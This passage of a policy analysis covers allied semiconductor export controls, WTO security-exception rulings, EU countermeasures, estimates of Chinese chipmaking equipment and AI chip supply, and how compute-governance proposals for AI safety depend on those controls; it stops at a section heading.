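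The Netherlands, Spain, France, Germany and Italy all chose to adopt their own national control lists in the two years before Allen and Goldston published their survey. Germany added wafer-inspection and dry-etching equipment to its list in July 2024, and its officials said they wanted to align with American controls. Four months earlier, Germany had been reluctant when the United States asked it to block shipments of Carl Zeiss's optical components to China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the survey.

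The Commission has acknowledged that it "does not have the necessary legal provisions" to impose uniform EU export controls, but it can update the common list to reflect commitments member states have made through the international regimes. It used this power in November 2025 to add ASML's newer immersion machines, although Russia had been blocking new technology controls at Wassenaar. The update is the biggest change in EU law since the survey, but it did not give the EU an entity list or a foreign direct product rule.

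### What the trade rules forbid

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the World Trade Organization's (WTO's) main treaty on trade in goods. Its Article XI forbids members to prohibit or restrict exports, including through export licences, but allows duties, taxes and other charges. An American, Dutch or Japanese licence requirement that lets officials refuse a sale therefore almost certainly breaches the article unless an exception applies.

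The main exception, Article XXI, allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests (text in the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions*, 2025). The action must relate to nuclear materials, to arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or to a "war or other emergency in international relations".

Governments disagree about how much of the provision the words "which it considers" apply to. If they apply to all of it, a government can decide for itself that an emergency exists, and no complaint against it can succeed. If they apply only to necessity, a WTO panel can review the other conditions, including whether an emergency exists.

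No panel ruled on this until 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, case DS512. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking or diverting Ukrainian goods on their way by road and rail to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel had no jurisdiction. In its report, WTO (2019), the panel rejected that argument because it would make a country's obligations depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member". It set this test for the emergency clause:

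1. A war or other emergency must objectively exist. An emergency can be armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic differences are not enough on their own.
2. The government must have acted during the emergency.
3. The government must identify its essential security interests in good faith. It has wide freedom to define them, but it must explain them more specifically the further the situation is from armed conflict.
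4. The measure must have a plausible connection with those interests.

The panel left each government to judge whether a measure that meets these conditions is necessary. It found that Russia's restrictions met them. The UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict, and Russia had imposed the restrictions during that situation. The panel found Russia's vague account of its interests "minimally satisfactory" because the danger to its border was obvious.

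A government with a commercial motive should worry about the good-faith requirement. The panel's example of bad faith was a country relabelling its trade interests as essential security interests. One aim of Dutch policy is technological leadership, and American legislators defend the MATCH Act partly as a way to stop allied toolmakers from taking American business. A complainant would certainly cite both facts, though neither would decide a case.

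### Later rulings and the American answer

A panel applied the same approach in 2020 to Qatar's complaint that Saudi Arabia had failed to protect a Qatari broadcaster from piracy. Saudi Arabia had cut diplomatic relations with Qatar, and the panel accepted that as an emergency. It also accepted that keeping the broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers could plausibly protect Saudi security. But it saw no plausible link between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates. A measure with no real connection to security can therefore fail even this fairly generous test.

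In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs and its labelling rule for Hong Kong goods. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged the 2018 tariffs, which Washington justified on security grounds. Third World Network reported that the panels did not find that Washington had imposed the tariffs during a war or other emergency. The labelling rule required goods from Hong Kong to name China as their origin. The panel in that case accepted that Washington was highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but it required something close to a breakdown in relations to justify the rule.

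The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) rejected the steel reports at once, maintaining that the WTO "has no authority to second-guess" a member's response to security threats (USTR, 2022). In USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2023), the American ambassador, María Pagán, argued that governments must "anticipate – not react to" threats, but that the panels would let a country act only after irreparable damage. She announced an appeal and said the United States would seek an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI from the WTO's members.

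Pagán's objection is stronger against the Hong Kong ruling than against the 2019 test, which includes latent conflict and heightened tension. The 2019 panel noted that the American drafters of the exception were thinking particularly of 1939 to 1941, when the United States had taken security measures but had not yet entered the Second World War. A government preparing for a war could probably meet that test if it showed that the danger was serious.

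She also proposed a different remedy, in which a country harmed by another's security measure could bring a "non-violation" complaint, arguing that the measure, though lawful, has taken away benefits it had reason to expect. The country could win a rebalancing of trade concessions but could not have the measure declared illegal. For export controls, this would resemble a side payment that the harmed country claims after the controls are imposed.

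The appeal ended the cases in practice, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. The shortage exists because the United States blocks appointments, which it has now done 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Measures*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely.

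A diplomatic solution does not look close. The WTO's ministerial conference of March 2026 ended without an overall declaration or agreement on its core priorities (World Economic Forum, *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026). Governments still file complaints. In November 2026, Brazil asked for a panel on additional American duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). A panel can embarrass a government and give the complainant a legal argument to use elsewhere.

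### South Korea against Japan

The only WTO dispute between allies over chip materials, DS590, ended in a diplomatic settlement. In July 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of three materials going to South Korea: photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats a wafer before lithography; hydrogen fluoride, used for etching and cleaning; and fluorinated polyimide, a film used in flexible displays. Japanese exporters had to apply for individual licences instead of using bulk ones. Japan then removed South Korea from its "white list" of trusted trading partners, and South Korea removed Japan from its own.

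Japan presented the change as export-control policy, but The Korea Times' *Korea drops WTO trade complaint against Japan* (2023) describes it as apparent retaliation for 2018 South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labour. South Korea complained to the WTO in September 2019, suspended the case that November and resumed it in June 2020. WTO members agreed to establish a panel the following month, but the panel never issued a ruling.

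The two governments reached a settlement less than three weeks after the underlying quarrel eased. On 6 March 2023 Seoul proposed that South Korean companies compensate the victims, and the two governments agreed to discuss lifting the curbs. Seoul halted the WTO case during the talks, according to Inquirer's *S.Korea to halt WTO dispute process while discussing Japan’s export curbs*. Officials met from 14 to 16 March. On 16 March, when President Yoon met Prime Minister Kishida in Tokyo, Japan agreed to restore the bulk licences. South Korea finished withdrawing the complaint on 23 March.

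The two governments described the exchange differently. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) says the Japanese ministry relaxed the controls because South Korea had improved its export-control system, but it also mentions Seoul's promise to withdraw the complaint. *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, links the two more directly, saying Seoul would withdraw the complaint "in return".

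The complaint therefore gave Seoul some leverage, though probably not much. It had been pending for three and a half years, and Japan acted only after Seoul made a much larger concession over compensation. The leverage may have come from the awkwardness of Japan's defence. A quarrel about compensation would not count as an emergency under the 2019 test, so Japan would have needed to show that the sales posed some military danger, or find another exception.

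The controls had lost some of their value to Japan by then. Allen and Goldston cite a World Bank analysis finding that Japanese firms had moved production of the controlled chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea. Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule to stop them. South Korea had also become more self-reliant in these materials, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Unlocks Three Key Semiconductor Materials*. Both governments were giving up something that mattered less than in 2019, which makes a settlement easier.

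South Korea's dispute with Japan is a limited guide for allies in a dispute with Washington. South Korea could offer to spare Japan a possible adverse ruling. The Netherlands could bring a complaint against an American chip rule only through the EU, and Washington could block any ruling by appealing it to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. The complaint would still cause Washington some embarrassment, which it has shown it can tolerate.

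### China against the chip controls

China opened case DS615 on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings, by requesting consultations with the United States on its October 2022 controls. China alleged that the controls restricted exports in breach of Article XI, discriminated between WTO members in breach of Article I, and broke rules on publishing and administering trade measures. It also cited WTO agreements on services, investment and intellectual property, according to USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*.

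China argued more broadly that Washington had stretched the idea of national security too far, Kanth (2022) reported in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*. Its commerce ministry also accused the United States of threatening the stability of global supply chains, according to the Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*.

Taiwan and Russia asked to join the consultations. In its reply to Taiwan, USTR repeated its position that the WTO could not review questions of national security. USTR lists the case as pending, with no documents later than February 2023. China does not appear to have requested a panel, though it has been allowed to since that month, because WTO rules let a complainant request one after 60 days of unsuccessful consultations.

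If a panel did hear the case, the United States would probably lose on Article XI and have to rely on the security exception. It could argue that relations with China and the danger of war over Taiwan amount to heightened tension or latent conflict, but that argument would be risky after the Hong Kong ruling. It might do better with the clause on goods that indirectly supply a military establishment, since BIS has always linked advanced chips to Chinese military modernisation. No panel in these cases has settled how far that clause extends.

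The military-supply argument is strongest for controls on selling a machine to a factory with military customers, and weakest for a countrywide ban that also stops sales to a phone maker. The US government responds that China merges civilian and military technology, which makes the two hard to separate. Even so, the narrow end-user controls that allies tend to favour are easier to defend under trade law than the countrywide controls the US wants them to adopt.

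China has little reason to pursue the case further. The United States would appeal, and a strict reading of Article XXI could be used against China's own restrictions on minerals. Filing the complaint let China present itself as the defender of trade rules while giving up almost nothing.

China could get further with a WTO case against the allies than with one against the United States. About 60 WTO members use a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, according to IDOS's *After Yaoundé*. The European Economic and Social Committee estimates that they account for around 60% of world trade. The EU and China belong to the arrangement, but the United States does not. In March 2023 Japan's cabinet decided to join, according to NTD's *Japan Agrees to Join Alternative WTO Trade-Dispute Resolution System* (2023). China could therefore challenge a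 Dutch or Japanese licence rule and obtain a final ruling even if the case were appealed.

The allies' country-neutral wording would help them against a charge of discrimination, but they would also need the security exception to defend against a complaint under Article XI. China has apparently not brought such a complaint. A case could take years, and the final sanction would be permission for China to restrict trade in return, which it already does without permission.

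### Europe's countermeasures

The EU has two legal instruments it might use against an American claim over ASML's machines. The older is the blocking statute of 1996, adopted against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for damage those laws cause. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously harm its interests or those of the EU.

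The EU's blocking statute has a poor record of keeping companies trading with a sanctioned country. The Commission updated the annex in 2018 to cover the reimposed American sanctions on Iran, but many large European firms left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. In 2021 the EU's highest court confirmed that a company could break the statute by ending a contract to comply with the listed sanctions, even if American authorities had not ordered it to. The court also told national courts to weigh the economic harm the company would suffer by keeping the contract.

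The annex to the EU's blocking statute covers American laws on Cuba and Iran, so the statute does not currently apply to American chip controls. The Commission could propose adding them. If they were added, ASML would face European penalties for complying with the controls and American penalties for violating them. The statute might strengthen ASML's excuse for ignoring an American order, but the company would still need American light sources to build its machines.

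The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, targets governments rather than companies. It defines economic coercion as applying or threatening a trade or investment measure to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The Commission investigates, and member governments decide by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred. If negotiations then fail, the EU can respond with tariffs or restrictions on exports, services, investment, public contracts or intellectual property.

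The MATCH Act's ultimatum to allies fits that definition fairly closely. Washington would answer that it was only regulating the use of American technology. The EU's most forceful response would be to restrict exports of lithography machines to American factories, but that would hurt ASML too. A tariff on unrelated American goods would spread the cost more widely, and so would US retaliation.

The EU does not appear to have used either instrument against the chip controls, or formally proposed doing so, despite the calls in the Dutch parliament for European measures. Several governments urged the Commission to consider the Anti-Coercion Instrument during the 2025 dispute over American tariffs, but the EU negotiated a deal without using it.

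The process is also slow. The Commission's investigation can take about four months and the governments' decision about two more, before any negotiation or response. That might just fit within the 240 days that the House committee's version of the MATCH Act allows, but not within the Senate's 150. It would have been far too slow for Nexperia, where the Dutch minister suspended his order after fifty days.

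## How much chipmaking capacity did delays and exemptions let through?

Delays and exemptions probably let China buy a few billion dollars' worth of allied chipmaking equipment a year that matching controls would have stopped. That equipment included immersion DUV lithography machines, which no American firm sells. But American toolmakers sold China more than ASML and Tokyo Electron combined, mostly because American rules allowed it. China's output of AI chips now depends more on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than on lithography machines.

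### What China bought

Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment was $49.3 billion in 2025, 0.5% below the record set in 2024, according to SEMI (2026), the equipment industry's trade association. SEMI had forecast a decline. The table's figures for earlier years come from SEMI's annual releases and ASML's annual reports.

| Year | Equipment spending in China, $ billion | Share of world spending | China's share of ASML's revenue |
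|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 29.6 | 29% | 15% |
| 2022 | 28.3 | 26% | 14% |
| 2023 | 36.6 | 34% | 26% |
| 2024 | 49.6 | 42% | 36% |
| 2025 | 49.3 | 36% | about 30% |
| 2026 | not yet published | not yet published | about 20% expected |

SEMI counts every factory in China, including those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, so Chinese companies bought somewhat less than these totals.

China accounted for 30% of ASML's sales in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and the company forecasts a fifth for 2026 (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Chinese purchases have fallen less sharply than this share because demand for AI chips has increased ASML's sales everywhere else. The company's revenue reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its sales for the whole year come to about €40 billion, China's share would be worth €8 billion, compared with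 roughly €10 billion in 2024.

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025, gives the best breakdown by supplier. The committee obtained sales data from the five largest toolmakers: the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, along with ASML and Tokyo Electron. The five companies received $38 billion from Chinese customers in their 2024 financial years, which was 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022.

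The committee doesn't publish totals for each country, but we can estimate them from its percentages. ASML's Chinese revenue was about $11 billion and Tokyo Electron's about $6 billion, which leaves about $21 billion for the three American firms. Tom's Hardware reports that the American firms' Chinese revenue was $19 billion in 2025, even though direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34%. The American firms also have factories in Singapore and Malaysia.

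### Did buying rise before the controls took effect?

If Chinese factories were stockpiling, their purchases should have risen between the first news of a control and the date it took effect, then fallen. SEMI's quarterly figures show a clear rise but no clear fall.

| Control | First public notice | In force | Chinese purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls | January 2023 (press reports) | July and September 2023 | $5.9 billion in the first quarter of 2023, $11.1 billion in the third |
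| Dutch control on older immersion machines | October 2023 (American claim) | September 2024 | Orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024 |
| US controls on HBM and more machines | Mid-2024 (press reports) | December 2024 | $11.9 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024, $10.3 billion in the next |
| Dutch and Japanese controls on measuring tools | January 2025 | April and May 2025 | $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025, then an average of $13 billion |

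China's purchases of chipmaking equipment almost doubled during 2023, while the Dutch and Japanese governments were writing their rules and companies were waiting for them to apply. Some of this timing was coincidental, as ASML attributed much of its growth in China that year to orders from earlier years, when other customers had taken most of its output. Purchases of uncontrolled equipment then kept China's total high, at $12.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024, according to Evertiq's *Global chip equipment billings up 21% in Q1 2025* (2025).

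Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment fell 14% in the quarter after the American rule of December 2024. The drop looks like the end of a rush to buy before the rule. But purchases recovered within months, and Evertiq's *Semiconductor equipment billings increased 11% YoY in 3Q25* (2025) reports that shipments to China helped raise the world total in the third quarter. Chinese companies seem to be preparing for a long series of controls, so it is hard to tie a particular purchase to a particular deadline.

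The lithography orders are better evidence. The House committee found that Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero when the Dutch government restricted both machines in late 2023. Orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. Chinese customers bought 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, up from 26% in 2022. Buyers said they wanted the older machines for ordinary chips, but SMIC can also use them to make 7-nanometre chips, with lower yields.

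The Dutch exemption for the NXT:1980i was only partly responsible for the declared sales. The US rule of October 2023 applied to these machines only when they were going to advanced factories, so an identical Dutch rule would still have allowed most of those sales.

IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories.

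### Who supplied the companies on American lists?

The House committee also counted sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on the Entity List, the Treasury's list of barred investments or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In 2024, ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment and services to companies already on one of these lists, Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, and the three American firms together sold $786 million. From 2022 to 2024, allied sales to these customers more than tripled, while American sales fell by 56%. The committee does not allege that any of the sales broke the law.

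These figures allow a rough estimate of what the allies' exemption from American rules let through. Allied sales to listed companies were at most $1.4 billion in 2022. If they had then fallen by 56%, as the American firms' did, they would have been about $0.6 billion in 2024. They were actually $4.2 billion. The difference of $3.6 billion is about a tenth of what China spent with the five toolmakers that year. (This arithmetic is the author's own.)

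That estimate may be too high, because American sales to listed companies fell partly as business moved elsewhere. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on a list dropped by $900 million, but its sales to all the companies Washington had listed by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that newer firms were standing in for listed ones. SwaySure, for example, was a major customer of all five toolmakers before Washington added it to the Entity List in December 2024.

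The gap between American and allied firms nearly disappears once these later additions are counted. Two of the American toolmakers earned 20% of their 2024 revenue from companies that were on a list by February 2025, and ASML and Tokyo Electron earned 19%. American firms mostly obeyed the lists, but buyers were added too late to prevent many of these sales.

BIS also approved many sales to companies it had already listed. The committee obtained licensing records from two toolmakers that had asked to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 149 of their 262 applications and refused 27. Most of the rest were pending or had been sent back without a decision. The approved equipment was probably for older chips, because BIS's policy was to presume refusal only for tools uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres and below.

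### HBM before December 2024

Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The House committee cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would make 800,000 Ascend 910C processors in 2025 from stockpiled HBM, then only about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained scarce. Each 910C uses eight HBM stacks, so 800,000 processors would need 6.4 million stacks.

Hardly any of that memory could have come from Chinese factories. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, projected that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce about two million stacks in 2026. At that rate, the stockpile would have equaled more than three years of CXMT's output.

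The US government's estimate for 2025 was much lower, at most 200,000 Ascend chips. Those would need 1.6 million stacks, so the size of the stockpile is uncertain by a factor of about four. Some of the stockpiling may also have been unlawful, since the committee attributes the higher production figure to wafers that a foundry may have supplied in violation of export controls.

Allied bargaining only partly explains why buyers had so much time. BIS could restrict South Korean HBM without Seoul's consent, but it put the memory controls in the same package as equipment controls it was negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands. In August 2024, four months before BIS issued the rule, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were stockpiling in anticipation of it.

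### From ten lithography machines to a share of world computing

The example below estimates how much AI computing power a delayed control on immersion machines could allow. It takes ten NXT:1980i machines, about 3% of the number thought to be running in China, and assumes that a factory uses them only to make Ascend 910C processors. The arithmetic is the author's own.

This section gives computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the usual method, which divides a chip's peak speed at eight-bit arithmetic by the H100's.

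| Step | Assumption | Result for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines to exposures | Rated speed of 275 wafers an hour, achieved half the time | 12 million exposures |
| Exposures to wafers | 35 immersion exposures per 7-nanometre wafer | 344,000 wafers |
| Wafers to working dies | 80 dies per wafer, of which 40% work | 11 million dies |
| Dies to processors | Two dies in each 910C | 5.5 million processors |
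| Processors to computing power | One 910C equals 0.875 of an H100 | 4.8 million H100-equivalents |
| Share of new world supply | American companies add 24 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | 17% |

The speed comes from ASML's specifications. The number of exposures, the die count and the yield are assumptions, because SMIC doesn't publish them. The House committee rates Nvidia's GB300 at about four 910Cs, and by the figures in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a B300, which is the same generation of chip, is worth 3.5 H100s. Together, these make a 910C worth about 0.875 H100s. The total for American companies is an Institute for Progress estimate of 6.89 million B300-equivalents, which David Feith cites in an article for the Hudson Institute.

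China can't get near the alarming figure of 17%, because 5.5 million processors would need 44 million stacks of HBM. With CXMT's two million stacks, the factory could finish about 250,000 processors. These would provide about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.9% of the new world supply. Making their dies would take less than half of one machine's annual capacity.

Even if the yield were 20% and each wafer needed 70 exposures, ten machines could still make dies for about 1.4 million processors, more than five times as many as the available memory allows. In practice, a factory spreads the work over many more machines and also needs etching, deposition and packaging tools, but the number of immersion machines clearly does not limit Ascend production today.

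The equipment that matters most for AI may therefore be the tools that help CXMT make HBM. According to the House committee, CXMT bought from four of the five toolmakers, and a sister company on no American list bought from all five. The December 2024 decision to leave CXMT off the Entity List could turn out to have helped Chinese AI more than the delay over the NXT:1980i, although the same package restricted the tools for making advanced HBM.

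### How many AI chips does China make?

Estimates of Huawei's production vary widely, partly because analysts count different products. The last column is the author's conversion.

| Year | Estimate | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | US government: at most 200,000 Ascend chips | at most 175,000 |
| 2025 | Higher analysis cited by the House committee: 800,000 Ascend 910Cs | 700,000 |
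| 2026 | SemiAnalysis, without foreign HBM: 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs | 220,000–260,000 |
| 2026 | Institute for Progress, as cited by Feith: 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 220,000–560,000 |
| 2026 | Somala and Bye: 1.5 million chips | 750,000 |

Somala and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, made the most recent estimate, in September 2026. They count mostly Huawei's newer Ascend 950, which is about half as fast as an H100. SemiAnalysis made its forecast a year earlier, before Huawei had announced memory of its own design. That may explain some of the difference, but Huawei's memory supply is still the least certain part of any estimate.

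Even the highest figure for 2026 is small by American standards. Somala and Bye estimate that Nvidia will make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and that each will be about seven times as fast. They estimate that Nvidia's chips will have roughly 25 times as much computing power in total. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

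Huawei is limited by memory and by how densely SMIC can pack transistors. Without EUV, SMIC has to redesign its chips around the limits of older machines, and SemiAnalysis says each step forward "adds cost and process risk". Huawei plans to compensate by stacking processor dies, but Somala and Bye do not expect this in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia.

SMIC's wafer capacity is less of a constraint than memory. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether China could catch up by doubling SMIC's wafer output and relying on advanced packaging. On the figures above, extra wafers would help Huawei little unless its memory supply also grew.

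Huawei admitted in September 2026 that its customers want more chips than it can make, even as it brought forward the training version of its next processor by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Chips that Washington let through

China can also buy finished American chips, within limits that Washington sets itself. The January 2026 licensing rule could permit exports of up to one million H200-class chips, according to the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so one million would count as a million H100-equivalents, more than any estimate of Huawei's output for the year.

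It would also roughly double the computing power that Chinese companies legally own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that they held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents have been sold since 2022, so the Chinese share is about one million.

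Actual sales have been far smaller. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales in the quarter to October 2026 equals about 90,000 chips at an assumed price of $27,000 each. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would add greatly to that number if Beijing let them in.

Supporters argue that these sales reduce demand for Huawei's chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, replies that Huawei can't meet Chinese demand and that Beijing will protect Huawei's market through procurement rules. If so, American chips add to China's total supply. Beijing's hold on H200 imports in 2026 supports this view.

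The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million chips is three times what the Institute for Progress thinks the rule could permit, so the calculation works better as a warning against further loosening than as a forecast.

Smuggling adds an unknown amount. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its 5% figure but cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist of more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s. The A100 is older and slower than the H100, so the total may be below 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such estimates probably miss the most successful smugglers.

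### Which cause let through the most?

| Cause | Best available measure | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Allied delay | ASML's Chinese revenue rose by €4.3 billion in 2023 | Much of the increase may have been old orders or uncontrolled machines |
| Exemptions for allies | About $3.6 billion in extra sales to listed companies in 2024 | Assumes allied sales would have fallen as American sales did |
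| Gaps in US rules and US firms' own sales | About $21 billion in 2024 and $19 billion in 2025 | How much of the equipment serves advanced chips |
| US approvals of AI chip sales | Up to one million H200-class chips in 2026 | How many Beijing will admit |
| Smuggling | More than 100,000 chips | Almost everything |

Equipment sales by American firms are the largest category by value, and American rules allowed most of them. This ranking is fairly secure because the amounts come from company accounts and the gap is wide. But it compares total American sales with estimates of only the extra sales that allied policies allowed, and most of the American equipment probably went to factories making ordinary chips. If only a sixth of that equipment helped make advanced chips, the American contribution would be about as large as that of the allied exemptions.

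For lithography the order is reversed, since every immersion scanner in a Chinese factory came from ASML or Nikon. Washington's narrow 2023 rule also contributed to the later sales. The Dutch delay let China receive some of ASML's best immersion machines, which can be used to make 5-nanometre-generation chips.

Washington's chip approvals could let through more AI computing power than any of the other causes. Chinese companies could also lawfully rent American chips abroad until November 2026, and this gap in Washington's rules may have mattered even more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about nine million H100-equivalents were commercially available to rent worldwide. Chinese customers used only part of that capacity, but 3% of it would have exceeded SemiAnalysis's forecast for Huawei's 2026 output.

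### Do tighter controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

In October 2026 ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, repeated the company's warning that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), a *Global Times* article that cites Reuters. The reasoning is that a Chinese factory that can buy an ASML machine has little reason to help a domestic supplier debug an inferior one.

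That week ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The two statements are compatible if access to ASML's machines explains the lack of motivation. But Fouquet's assessment also means that seven years without EUV machines and three years of limits on immersion machines have not yet produced a serious rival.

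Chinese toolmakers have done better outside lithography. According to the House committee, their share of the Chinese equipment market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, and their share of the world market rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. Customers who had lost access to American etching and deposition tools must have contributed to the increase. But it also followed years of heavy state support, so the controls explain only part of it. In 2015, well before the restrictions, China had set a target of making its own immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030.

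The committee argues that tighter controls would change little because Beijing is already spending as much as its toolmakers can absorb. A state fund has raised about $100 billion for the chip industry over three rounds, and a subsidiary of the toolmaker SiCarrier recently raised $2.8 billion. But funding is a weak test of ASML's claim, because a new toolmaker also needs factories willing to try its machines, and a ban on foreign machines would make them willing.

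Lithography machines are still the hardest chipmaking tools for China to replace with its own. SMIC is testing a prototype immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to SiCarrier. Tom's Hardware reports that no one has confirmed SMEE's scanner in production use. The House committee concluded in 2025 that China had not produced a commercially viable DUV machine. It called optics a particular weakness, since Chinese firms have no equivalent of the lenses and mirrors that Carl Zeiss supplies to ASML.

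Forecasts of when China will make its own advanced lithography machines differ by a few years. Somala and Bye expect China to have no domestic source of the machines needed for the densest chips until after 2030. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told *Global Times* that China's lithography industry would gradually become competitive between 2028 and 2030. Xiang has an incentive to be optimistic, but even on his timetable, a ban in 2027 would leave China without a competitive supplier for at least a year.

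Critics cited by IO+ warn that a servicing ban could lead Chinese chipmakers to take apart and copy the scanners they already own, since they would no longer have a maintenance relationship to protect. Taking a machine apart would teach them a good deal about its design, but not how to make the optics.

Chinese progress in lithography so far gives little support to ASML's warning, which the company has a commercial interest in making. The House committee quotes an earlier comment by Peter Wennink, ASML's previous chief executive, that if China were shut out, the factories "would be built somewhere else" and ASML's outlook for 2030 would hardly change.

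## Which AI safety proposals depend on these controls?

Allied concessions weaken proposals to slow China's AI development, because those proposals depend directly on the chip controls. The bargaining does less damage to proposals that China would have to join, because they depend more on knowing where its chips and factories are than on denying it chipmaking machines.

### The case for governing hardware

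*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the first full case for governing AI through computing hardware. It argued that four properties make hardware easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Hardware is detectable, because leading models need such large data centres. It is excludable, because a supplier can keep it from a particular user, which is much harder to do with a file. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, a few companies dominate several steps of its production.

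Governments could use these properties to see who is developing AI, influence who gets computing power (as export controls do), and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues listed a dozen policies, including a chip registry and physical limits on how many chips can work together, but disagreed among themselves about which were desirable.

Allied bargaining affects only two of the four properties. Each machine sold to China makes hardware a little harder to withhold and its production a little less concentrated. But a data centre full of Huawei chips uses at least as much electricity as one full of Nvidia chips, and an inspector who gets inside can count either kind of chip.

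Later work has mostly made the argument more cautious. Sastry and colleagues had listed better algorithms as a limit on what governing hardware can achieve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) treat them as a reason to restrict research as well as hardware. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, and their draft agreement would ban large training runs.

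Their draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, because a cluster that size would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the most the draft allows for one training run. But they also cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a capability that now takes 10^24 operations would take 1/81 as many, and 16 H100s could reach it in about nine days. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise warns that AI would keep improving through data and algorithms if governments controlled only hardware. It also suggests prohibiting research into decentralised training, because such training could let developers avoid the large clusters that inspectors can find.

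American policy has also changed since 2024, when Sastry and colleagues cited an executive order that required companies to report large computing clusters to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Slowing a rival to gain time

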